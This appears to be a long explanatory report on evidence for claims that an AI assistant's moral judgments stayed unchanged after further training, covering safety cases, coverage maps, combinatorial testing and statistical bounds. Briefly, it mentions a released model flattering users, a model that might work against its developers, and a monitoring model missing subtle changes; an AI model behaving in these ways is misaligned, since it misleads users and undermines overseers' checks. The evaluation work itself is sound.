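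A company that announces "1,000 verdicts unchanged, so values preserved" leaves out the argument in this way. Writing down the six premises supplies the argument but not the missing evidence from development. The company could provide some of that evidence by showing, for example, that it mixed moral cases into the tax training to keep the assistant's judgments from changing, and that this worked in earlier updates.

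The criticism is somewhat harsh, since Clymer and colleagues said that their framework could be adapted to decisions during training and recommended continuous monitoring by auditors. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports a more radical objection from Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. It replies that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

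That reply describes the practice at its best. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, and they can become mere paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006. So the engineering tradition gives AI developers a good way to expose weak steps, but no proof that writing a safety case makes a system safer.

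### Joining the premises

Suppose that the company finds good evidence for every premise. The conclusion might still lack support, because the pieces of evidence may not fit together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states the general point as a non-composition principle:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the longer inference formed by drawing C₁ and then C₂. "Warr" means that the evidence justifies an inference for its intended use. The formula means that evidence can justify each inference separately without justifying the two in sequence. Reynolds's real example is of companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or invented content, on the grounds that the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. When researchers tested two of these tools, they found hallucinations in more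 than 17% of queries. The databases were real, but the companies had offered no evidence about the step from the database to the answer.

The conclusion of one inference may not match the starting point of the next. Reynolds proposes describing both in terms of the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, and then comparing them. Suppose the company supports its extension premise by testing the bare model on short stories, and its measurement premise with a study of last year's assistant, which had instructions and a search tool, helping office workers. Even if both studies are excellent, they concern different systems, cases and periods, so the verdicts that stayed the same in the first are not the verdicts that were linked to conduct in the second. The company needs a further study to connect the two.

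Even when inferences fit together, combining them can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a second model reviews the assistant's answers before users see them, and over many past updates this reviewer caught 900 of 1,000 changed verdicts. Another analysis of the same updates and cases finds that few verdicts changed when the anchors all held. The company concludes that few verdicts will change and that the reviewer will catch 90% of those. But suppose the 900 were gross changes, such as approving of theft, and the 100 it missed were subtle. An update that makes gross changes will usually overturn an anchor, so the updates that pass the anchor test are mostly those that make subtle changes, and the reviewer may catch almost none of these.

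Reynolds gives the formula behind this kind of failure:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

In the company's case, B is the result of the anchor test, D is whether a verdict changed, and Z is whether a changed verdict reaches a user. The sum runs over the possible values d of D. The formula needs the reviewer's success rate for updates with a given anchor result, P(Z | D, B), but the company has only the average over all updates, P(Z | D). It could use the average if, once D is known, the anchor result carried no further information about the reviewer's success rate, but here it plainly carries some.

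If the same team drew the map, wrote the anchors and decided which changes count as serious, one blind spot could undermine the map, sampling and tolerance premises all at once. Three favourable reports from that team are therefore weaker evidence than three from people who worked separately.

Reynolds also distinguishes evidence that continues a chain from evidence that replaces it. The company could draw a random sample of real conversations and compare what the old and new assistants do in each. That would support the rate claim directly, without needing a coverage map and while relying little on the anchors. A company that could run such a study probably should, but it would be wrong to present the study as confirming the anchor argument, since it would bypass most of that argument.

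Michael Kane's account of validity in educational testing already asks people to support every assumption in an argument, and Reynolds agrees that it can accommodate the principle. Reynolds adds a procedure for finding the unsupported links. The procedure suits AI companies, where different teams often produce the evidence at different times and somebody else assembles it.

### Putting a number on confidence

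The company's directors may ask how confident they should be in the whole argument. That confidence is a different number from the 1 in 1,000 in the rate claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecast is that tomorrow will be sunny, the confidence is how often such forecasts have come true.

The simplest method treats the premises as independent and multiplies:

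confidence = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

With 90% confidence in each premise, overall confidence is 53%. To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99.1% in each. Barrett and colleagues found much the same in a small part of a published safety case about cyberattacks, where each of seven components needed about 99.3% for an overall figure of 95%. They doubt that developers can reach such levels where the judgments concern an uncertain future.

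If we don't assume the premises are independent, six premises at 90% each could give any overall probability from 40%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if all six always fail together. These are all probabilities that the argument works, and the assistant's values might have survived the update even if one of the premises is false.

More elaborate methods have a poor record. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and found examples where nine gave implausible results. They had no suitable example to work from for the other three. One method gave 90.0% confidence that a system was safe when an analyst was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When they lowered the analyst's confidence to 0.1%, it still gave 86.4%. The equivalent here would be to disbelieve the map premise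 almost completely and remain 86% confident in the conclusion.

Another method rated an argument about 21 hazards at 0.765 out of 1, even though the evidence on one hazard had failed. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled nineteen of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the rating fell to 0.079. A coverage map is open to the same problem, because the company can count deception as one topic or as twenty. In another example, the method let good test evidence outweigh a bad record in operation. OpenAI made a similar mistake, without using a formula, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users despite its testers' doubts.

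Bloomfield and Rushby have replied with a method that, they argue, avoids these counterexamples. They had earlier proposed multiplying confidences or adding up doubts, but no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low figures and largely ignore the structure of the argument. Their new method takes account of how the sub-claims relate. For instance, two different kinds of test for the same fault can raise confidence, because one may catch what the other misses. The anchor argument gains little from this, since its six premises serve different purposes and none can replace another. Bloomfield and Rushby also insist that people check the logic and answer the defeaters before they calculate anything, and they stress that the inputs remain subjective judgments.

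*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another option, which is to report the number of defeaters resolved out of the number raised, such as 17 out of 20. This avoids false precision, but it gives trivial and fatal defeaters equal weight, and a company can improve its score by raising fewer defeaters.

Numbers can still help the company decide where to spend its effort. If its staff put 99% on the sampling premise and 60% on the map premise, they know to work on the map premise next. But they should not present the product of such guesses as the probability that the assistant kept its values. If an outside reviewer names a feature that the map omits, and nobody can show that it makes no difference, the rule for unanswered defeaters makes the preservation claim unsupported, whatever the calculated figure.

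## Mapping the space of moral situations

The map premise is that the company's list includes every feature that could make the updated assistant judge differently. Engineers who test robots and cars rely on similar lists and have had to decide what it means to cover a space of situations that nobody can list in full.

### Coverage of situations and scenarios

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests exercise, for example by counting the lines of code that have run at least once. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argue that this is not enough for robots, because a robot can fail on something its program doesn't represent. Suppose a delivery robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers who try all three have covered every distinction in the software, but they won't discover that it has no instructions for snow. Alexander and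 colleagues therefore propose counting the real-world situations that the tests include.

In their example, the testers of a self-driving car list 15 shapes of road junction and four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. If the car must meet each shape and each kind of road user at least once, the testers have 19 items to cover. If it must meet each kind of road user at each shape of junction, they have 60. Testing all 60 is more likely to reveal that the car turns alongside a lorry without allowing for the swing of the lorry's back wheels. But the testers could still miss this fault if they tested the relevant junction with a lorry coming from another direction.

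Anyone who puts two situations in the same box assumes that the system will treat them alike, or at least fail in the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the *uniformity hypothesis*, and they think a coverage figure has little value without a theory that makes the hypothesis plausible. A moral map relies on the same hypothesis. If the company fills its box for deception between relatives with a story about a surprise party, it assumes that this story can stand in for one about a son who lies to his mother about her bank balance.

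Makers of automated vehicles can also draw scenarios from recorded traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes how more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories were collected from HighD, a set of recordings made on German motorways. Under certain conditions, the scenarios covered 100% of what the metrics looked for in the recordings. But a car that can handle all of these scenarios may still be unprepared for a town, and the paper leaves the completeness of the data to future research. Similarly, according to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), grouping scenarios by their features represents the whole space only if the list of features is complete.

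### Pairs and triples of features

Even a modest map has too many combinations to test them all. Suppose the company describes every situation by ten features, each with four options. One feature might be the relationship between the people involved (relatives, friends, colleagues or strangers), and another might be what is at stake (money, health, reputation or feelings). That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

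*Combinatorial coverage* requires much less. The tests must include every combination of values for each pair of features, or each triple, and the other features can take any values. Ten features with four values each form 45 pairs with 16 combinations per pair, for a total of 720 combinations. They form 120 triples with 64 combinations per triple, for a total of 7,680.

The number of test cases is smaller still, because a case that specifies all ten features contains 45 of the 720 pairs and 120 of the 7,680 triples. A set of cases that includes every required combination is called a covering array. Covering all pairs takes at least 16 cases, because any two features have 16 combinations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo write in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that testers may in practice need two or three times the minimum.

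| Features combined | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of cases | Two to three times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 32–48 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 128–192 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 512–768 |
| All 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | – |

With 1,000 cases, the company could cover every combination of four features, though not of five, which would take at least 1,024. But it would have to write the cases for this purpose. Anchors that staff have collected over several years will cover some combinations many times and miss others.

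A suite that covers every pair can still miss many triples. If it has 32 cases, it contains at most 32 × 120 = 3,840 triples, half of the total. Suppose the updated assistant excuses a lie only when the lie saves money, the sum is small and the victim is an institution. The suite may contain no case with all three features.

### Whether moral judgment resembles software

The argument for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from records of software faults. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One examined medical device recalls, 109 of which had enough detail to identify what triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex failure required four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70%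 of failures, and no failure required more than six.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure in a system involves more than a certain number of factors, then testing all combinations of that number of factors is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

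Moral cases don't fit the conditions for this result well. Kuhn and colleagues assume that each variable has a small set of distinct values and that the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. But harm and trust vary by degree, and whether an act is a betrayal may depend on what two people promised each other years ago. Testers also can't know in advance how many conditions the most complex fault requires, so Kuhn and colleagues suggest consulting the failure history of similar systems. For an assistant, that history would be a record of which verdicts changed in past updates and which features each change depended on.

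Combinatorial testing may also be poorly suited to neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that it assumes most failures involve few factors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects that combinatorial criteria ignore the statistical nature of neural networks' inferences. A conventional program may contain a faulty rule that applies only when two conditions hold, such as zero altitude and a volume below 2.2 in NIST's example, but a language model's verdict is more likely to reflect many influences at once.

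There is some evidence that single features matter a great deal. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule to achieve some good. The study changed one feature at a time, by spelling out the benefits, describing the suffering vividly or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all of the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Tests of small combinations of features could detect shifts of this kind.

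Verdicts are harder to test in this way because they result from weighing features against each other. An assistant might, for example, condemn an act when the points against it exceed the points in its favour. If deception counted 3 points against an act before the tax training and 2.5 afterwards, the verdict on a deceptive act would change only where the other features add up to at least 2.5 but less than 3 points in its favour. Whether a case falls in that range can depend on all nine other features, so changing one weight can change verdicts in cases that no small combination of features identifies.

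Testers could partly avoid this by measuring how firmly the assistant holds each verdict, for instance by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often it condemns the act. They should then be able to detect a lower weight for deception in many cases where the usual verdict stays the same. This works best when the verdict is fairly close, since an assistant that condemned an act 100 times out of 100 before the update may well do so again. It also assumes that deception always counts against an act to the same degree, which holists about reasons deny. With those reservations, tests of pairs and triples are reasonable for detecting shifts in graded judgments, but a poor basis for claiming that no verdicts have changed.

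### Existing maps of moral cases

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built an explicit map of moral situations in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, takes its categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each foundation has a good and a bad pole, such as care and harm. The ten single poles and the 40 pairs of poles from different foundations make 50 combinations. The researchers crossed these with four social domains (interpersonal, professional, societal and outgroup) to get 200 cells, and aimed for five short stories in each. Four cells, mostly involving sanctity, had only three or four usable stories, and the benchmark has 1,000 in all.

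The test measures whether a model lists the same morally relevant features after irrelevant material has been added to a story. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the eight main models averaged 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated stories. But the number of features they listed often changed, and Kilov and colleagues can't rule out that some of these changes were moral shifts too subtle for their measure.

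As a map, MORPH-1K has the advantage of covering every pair of poles from different foundations in every domain. A developer could use its cells to organise anchors. But the cells don't specify how much money is at stake, whether the harm is reversible or whether the victim agreed. The theory behind them is also disputed. Kilov and colleagues use it only to choose cases, and a better classification could replace it. They acknowledge that the theory is Western and that all their cases are in English.

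*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) maps conflicts between values. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forces a trade-off, plus two versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. One request is for a story that makes shoplifting by 14-year-olds look exciting, with no moral lesson. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios and identified a diverse subset of 300,000.

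Twelve models responded to the scenarios, and each response was scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The responses diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Disagreement was associated with problems in the written rules. All five OpenAI models failed to comply clearly with OpenAI's published specification in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where they strongly disagreed with one another.

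This collection is huge, but its 150,000 pairs are less than 3% of the roughly 5.5 million that the 3,307 values can form, and most of the included pairs have only a few scenarios. The list of values also comes from a single family of models, so drawing more pairs from it would not add a concern that Claude never voiced.

Yoav Hollander has proposed a method for mapping moral situations. In a 2026 post on the blog of his company, Foretellix, he suggested adapting *coverage-driven verification*, which developers of automated vehicles use, to the alignment of AI systems. Developers would list dimensions such as the type of temptation, the AI's role and the severity of the possible harm. They would cross two dimensions at a time to form buckets, vary the rest at random, and record how thoroughly they had tested each bucket and how often the system failed in it. In Hollander's illustration, the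 bucket for an AI chief executive tempted by profit has had only 23% of its planned tests, so its failure rate of 0.5% is not yet reassuring.

The developers then revise the map. If it matters whether a profit is short-term or long-term, they split the bucket. If two dimensions interact strongly, they test all combinations of their values. Anyone with a hunch can copy the map, add a dimension, try a few cases and discard the copy if they find nothing. Hollander calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result", and describes its application to alignment as reasoning by analogy.

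David Manheim objected that the method would be largely superfluous for a developer like Anthropic, which tries to give its models good character, since executives don't become more ethical with experience. Manheim made an exception for detecting deterioration during later training. Hollander replied that the method is meant to find where the character training held and where it failed unnoticed. Hollander thinks a developer who relies on character needs this more than others, because an instruction to be good doesn't explicitly cover, for example, fixing prices with a competitor. A preservation check falls under Manheim's exception, since it looks for exactly this kind of deterioration.

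Hollander raises two further problems. The first is that failure rates become meaningless against an adversary who seeks out the worst case, so the method offers less protection against a model that is already working against its developers. The second is that the map may need an unlimited number of dimensions. An AI chief executive could enter any line of business, each with its own moral risks. Hollander suggests making separate maps for different kinds of business, or organising a map by how harm occurs, but admits that this needs much more thought. An assistant for general advice has the same problem, because its users can raise any subject.

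### Features nobody has listed

A map for testing preservation must include features that no moral theory would mention. Wasson and colleagues note that the order and wording of cases affect people's moral judgments as well as models'. Sauter and Schirmer's experiment added vivid emotional descriptions to dilemmas without changing their outcomes, so a map that listed only who suffers and how badly would have omitted these descriptions. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't ensure a similar response to the added context. Conversely, one model matched the majority view of human respondents on only 35% of the originals, but its judgments shifted under the emotional descriptions in a pattern fairly close to theirs.

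Hollander uses the term *spec bug* for a failure in a situation that the specification doesn't address because nobody thought of it. Such failures are obvious afterwards but impossible to list in advance. Engineers look for them in accident databases, and Hollander proposes looking in antitrust cases and governance scandals too. The company could study court cases about the abuse of elderly relatives, or complaints to financial ombudsmen.

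The company could also test its map by planting faults, a technique that Alexander and colleagues recommend for evaluating coverage measures. One team would train a fault into a version of the assistant, such as excusing lies that save money, and a second team, given only the map, would try to detect the change. If the second team found 19 out of 20 planted changes, that would be real evidence for the map. However, the first team can only plant faults it has thought of, and accidental changes may not resemble them.

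A broader list of moral situations may help preserve values even in situations it omits. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained three small models on medical questions while making them rehearse older tasks, then measured how many correct answers survived on four unrehearsed tasks. Rehearsing four kinds of task preserved 89% to 96% of these answers, depending on the model. That was 3 to 4 percentage points more than the better of two sets with two kinds each. The result gives only indirect support to broad moral maps, because the tests covered knowledge and reasoning, and because rehearsal protects a model whereas an anchor test only checks it.

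Cho and colleagues also show why developers should compare individual answers in each box. In one experiment, average accuracy on the unrehearsed tasks rose by only 0.05 percentage points, even though 3.61% of answers had become right and 3.56% had become wrong. A map that records only the pass rate for each box can miss changes like these because they offset each other.

None of these methods can fully establish the map premise. At best, they support the weaker claim that the map accounts for every changed verdict found so far. The company should therefore also compare the two versions on a random sample of real conversations, which doesn't require a map.

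### Why anchors cluster in easy cases

Anchors have to be settled cases, so few of them involve conflicts between values, such as a daughter's duty to her mother and her duty to her own children. The company could therefore test anchors in every box on its map and still have tested only the easy cases in each.

Suppose, in the points model, that users' questions about deception are spread evenly from 10 points in favour of the act to 10 points against, and that every anchor lies at least 5 points from the balance. If the weight of deception then falls by half a point, no anchor's verdict changes, but 0.5/20 = 2.5% of the verdicts on users' questions do. That is 25 times the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. Adding more anchors of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of them would lie near the balance.

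MORPH-1K has a similar bias by design. It started with 4,532 stories, rejected 318, and then chose those in each cell whose wording scored highest for the intended moral foundation, to get the clearest examples. Clear examples suit a test of whether a model can find the relevant features among distractions. The discarded stories might have been more useful for detecting small changes in judgment.

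A developer can correct much of this bias, because testing for preservation requires only the old verdict and the new one, not a correct answer. Reviewers may never agree on whether a daughter should move back home to care for her mother, but they can see whether the assistant's advice has changed. The scenarios on which Zhang and colleagues' twelve models disagreed would be a good source of test cases, since many of them are probably close calls for at least some models. A changed verdict on such a case isn't necessarily a mistake, so someone would have to compare it with the changes the company declared in advance. The anchors would still be useful for detecting large changes and changes that are clearly for the worse.

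### Shared blind spots

Alexander and colleagues warn that testers may make the same false assumptions as programmers, leaving gaps in the tests where the program has faults. They think a map reduces this danger, because people who list the elements of situations and then combine them will produce cases they would never have thought of directly. But the combinations can only include elements on the list, so if neither the programmers nor the testers think of snow, no case will contain it.

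The problem is worse with language models, because models now write many of the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the themes for MORPH-1K and GPT-5.4 wrote the stories, and both were among the eight models tested. Zhang and colleagues used three of the twelve models in their study to write its scenarios, rather than one, because each favoured certain topics and styles. Using three broadens the collection, but it still misses any topic that all three neglect.

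There is evidence that some models overlook or misjudge relevant features. In their 2025 experiments with distracting details, Kilov and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were significantly worse than people at judging the relative importance of the features they had identified. The MORPH-1K results are more encouraging about newer models, but they measure stability, meaning whether a model lists the same features with and without distractions. A model that never notices a feature will omit it from both lists, so the lists can still match perfectly. Kilov and colleagues accept that a model could pass by giving generic answers, and they rely on earlier comparisons with people as evidence that models handle the stories without distractions well.

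Hollander's proposal would add another shared source of error. It uses one map to choose both the training stories and the tests, so that the two continue to cover the same situations. That makes it easier to find and repair weak areas that are on the map. But if the map omits whether a liar profits, the developers will neither train nor test the assistant on that distinction. A preservation check should therefore include at least some cases from people who haven't seen the training map, preferably people with experience of the harms in question, such as debt advisers and carers.

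### Estimating what a sample has missed

A developer can estimate how much of actual use falls outside the kinds of case seen so far. The method goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains, its basic idea is to judge the probability of unseen events from the number of events that appeared exactly once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning and give the usual formula:

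P(next case is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of cases in a random sample, and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur once. Suppose the company draws 1,000 moral questions at random from its users' conversations, sorts them into kinds, and finds 40 kinds with a single question each. The estimated chance that the next question is of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4%. If one of the 1,000 questions is removed at random, there is a 4% chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so that its kind is missing from the other 999. The next user's question is compared with 1,000 questions instead of 999, so its chance of being of a new kind is almost the same.

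The sample must come from actual use. The formula would give a meaningless zero for a designed collection such as MORPH-1K, because its designers put at least three stories in every cell, so no cell has just one. The figure for the company's anchors would be equally meaningless, because staff chose them for being settled.

The result also depends on how finely the company sorts situations. Pal and colleagues sorted motion-sensor recordings first by 14 activities, such as walking, and then also by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which produced 78 observed states. The estimated share of use in thinly covered states rose with each refinement. With a still finer division, about 95% of use was estimated to lie in states with fewer than five examples. Merging states makes coverage look better without adding any data. If the company's map doesn't distinguish lies that save money from other lies,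 a question about a money-saving lie counts as familiar, and the estimate stays low however badly the assistant now handles that question.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will produce a *failure* of a new kind, which is closer to what the company needs. A developer who repeatedly checks an ordinary estimate and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop because of luck, so Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, no matter when the developer stops. The company could treat each undeclared changed verdict as a failure and keep sampling until the bound on the chance of a new kind of failure fell below its limit.

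To do this, the company would need a reliable way to detect changed verdicts and a consistent rule for deciding when two are of the same kind. A rule that treats every changed verdict about money as one kind would produce a low bound quickly, even though the next such change could be far worse than the first. Li and colleagues' method can allow for a known difference between the test cases and expected use, and for an imperfect automatic detector that people check. But if the tax update attracts users with new problems, and the company doesn't know how their questions differ, the guarantee no longer applies to them.

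Both methods estimate the total probability of the missing kinds but don't identify them. The 4% of questions in the company's example might be about wedding etiquette or about withholding medicine from a relative. Pal and colleagues offer a version that gives more weight to kinds with worse consequences, but to use it, the company would have to say how serious a mistake would be in situations it has not yet thought of.

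## How many unchanged verdicts support how strong a claim

The sampling premise requires enough cases, chosen in the right way. Even if the company's 1,000 anchors were an independent random sample of the moral questions its users ask, 1,000 unchanged verdicts would not be enough to support its claim.

### The zero-failure bound

If the update changed a share p of all verdicts, each randomly drawn case has a 1 − p chance of being unchanged, so the chance that n cases are all unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 cases, that chance is about 0.00004 if the update changed 1% of verdicts, but 37% if it changed 0.1%, the company's limit. Finding no changes in 1,000 cases therefore rules out a rate of 1% but is hardly evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

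By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is known as the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug safety specialists use it when a trial has found no cases of a side effect. They also apply it to subgroups such as one sex or age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For confidence levels other than 95%, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula to doctors running small trials. At 99%, for example, the 3 becomes 4.6.

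If none of 1,000 tested verdicts changed, the upper bound on the rate of changed verdicts is 0.3%. An assistant that has a million relevant conversations a day could still give about 3,000 changed verdicts daily.

| Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Clean random cases needed | Changed verdicts this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 | 450,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
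| 0.3% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1 |

The first row matters to anyone who divides cases among the cells of a map. MORPH-1K, for instance, had a target of five stories in each of its 200 cells. Five unchanged verdicts provide very little evidence about their own cell, even when the whole collection is large. The 45% is only an upper limit, not an estimate that nearly half the verdicts in the cell have changed.

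A test that allows no changed verdicts will also reject some good updates. Suppose an update changes 1 verdict in 5,000, which is well within the company's limit. If the company tests 2,995 random cases, it will find at least one change 45% of the time and reject the update. If it instead tests about 4,700 cases and allows one change, it has the same assurance about the limit, and this update passes 75% of the time. The company has to choose the plan before it looks at the results.

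### Hand-picked and related cases

The real anchors are not a random sample, since staff picked them for being settled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result on one population of cases puts no upper limit on the rate in another, unless something links the two. Every changed verdict could be in a kind of case that users raise constantly and the test never covers. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. This gap is unsurprising, because the prompts' designers were imitating attackers. But a clean result on those prompts can't be read as a rate for ordinary use, and neither can a clean result on the anchors.

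They are also related to each other. If staff wrote ten variations on a story about a landlord, the tenth adds little once the first nine have come through. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of cases in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the company's 1,000 anchors are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. With families of 25, they are equivalent to 294, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and prefers to model the dependence directly, but both methods raise the bound.

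Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't add cases either. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 harmful prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response judged worse than a refusal, and one of them did so in about half of its samples, so the 1,640 responses are far from 1,640 independent trials. If the company puts each of its 1,000 anchors to the assistant 100 times, it measures 1,000 verdicts precisely but still has at most 1,000 cases.

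Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who thinks a program is probably reliable but allows some chance that its test results are positively correlated. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's justified confidence in the program rises for a while and then falls. A reliable program would produce a very long clean run, but so would an unreliable one if the tests were unrepresentatively easy or the checker missed errors. Eventually, the run becomes better evidence of an unreliable program with flawed testing than of a reliable program.

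The decline disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the program having no faults at all, but there is then a limit to how confident the assessor can become. In Salako and Zhao's example of a nuclear safety system, the assessor starts 70% sure that the system is fault-free. If the same assessor gave a 10% probability to the test results being positively correlated, no number of clean tests could justify more than about 87.5% confidence that the system meets its target. There is reason to suspect such correlation with anchors, because they are easy by design and the assistant may have learned the answers from its training text. A company with 1,000 anchors would gain more from adding 200 unfamiliar cases than from adding another 1,000 anchors.

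### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A bound describes which rates the test has ruled out. The company's directors may want to know how far the test should shift their opinion, and Kaur supplies a formula for that. It compares two hypotheses, a worrying rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. A clean result on n independent cases multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

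Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Suppose the worrying rate of changed verdicts is the company's limit, 1 in 1,000, and the acceptable rate is its margin, 1 in 2,000. Then 1,000 random cases with no changed verdicts multiply the odds of the worrying rate by 0.61. A director who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still give the worrying rate a 38% chance. One changed verdict among the 1,000 would have multiplied the odds by only 1.21, since roughly one change is expected at either rate.

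Turned round, the formula gives the number of cases needed to cut the odds to a chosen fraction τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

In the company's example, it takes 4,602 cases to cut the odds that the version is bad to a tenth of their starting value. Kaur derives τ from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If releasing a bad version would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the test should cut them to a hundredth. That takes 9,204 cases with unchanged verdicts at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

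The required number of cases grows as the rate shrinks, so any limit on the size of the test implies a *boundary rate*, below which a clean result cannot reduce the odds of a problem by a given factor. If a test is limited to 100,000 independent cases, and r is one half, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of a problem rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for problems that rare and seek other kinds of evidence. The result also supports using benchmarks for more common problems. At a harm rate of 1%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds to a tenth, and some public collections are already that large.

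A test that separates good versions from bad ones more sharply needs far fewer trials. Suppose a team looks for changed verdicts about money, and would find one 90% of the time with a bad version and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If it finds none, the odds that the version is bad fall to a ninth of what they were. Random cases at 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 unchanged verdicts to match that. But a team that finds something to complain about in 90% of bad versions and 85% of good ones provides very little evidence when it finds nothing. These percentages are illustrations, and a real team's would have to be measured. To measure the success rate on bad versions, Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a version known to have the fault, which the company could make by planting one. The rate on acceptable versions is harder to measure, because it requires versions known to be acceptable.

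An investigator who asks 100 questions, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a different investigator who starts again without seeing the first one's notes.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced the same arithmetic decades earlier. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

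They also looked at the shortcut of fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and waiting for the 23rd to appear would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last repair.

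Littlewood also reports a result he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993, that a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when the two are equal. For the company, 1,000 unchanged verdicts from a random sample would mean an even chance that the next 1,000 are also unchanged. At a million conversations a day, 1,000 conversations take less than a minute and a half.

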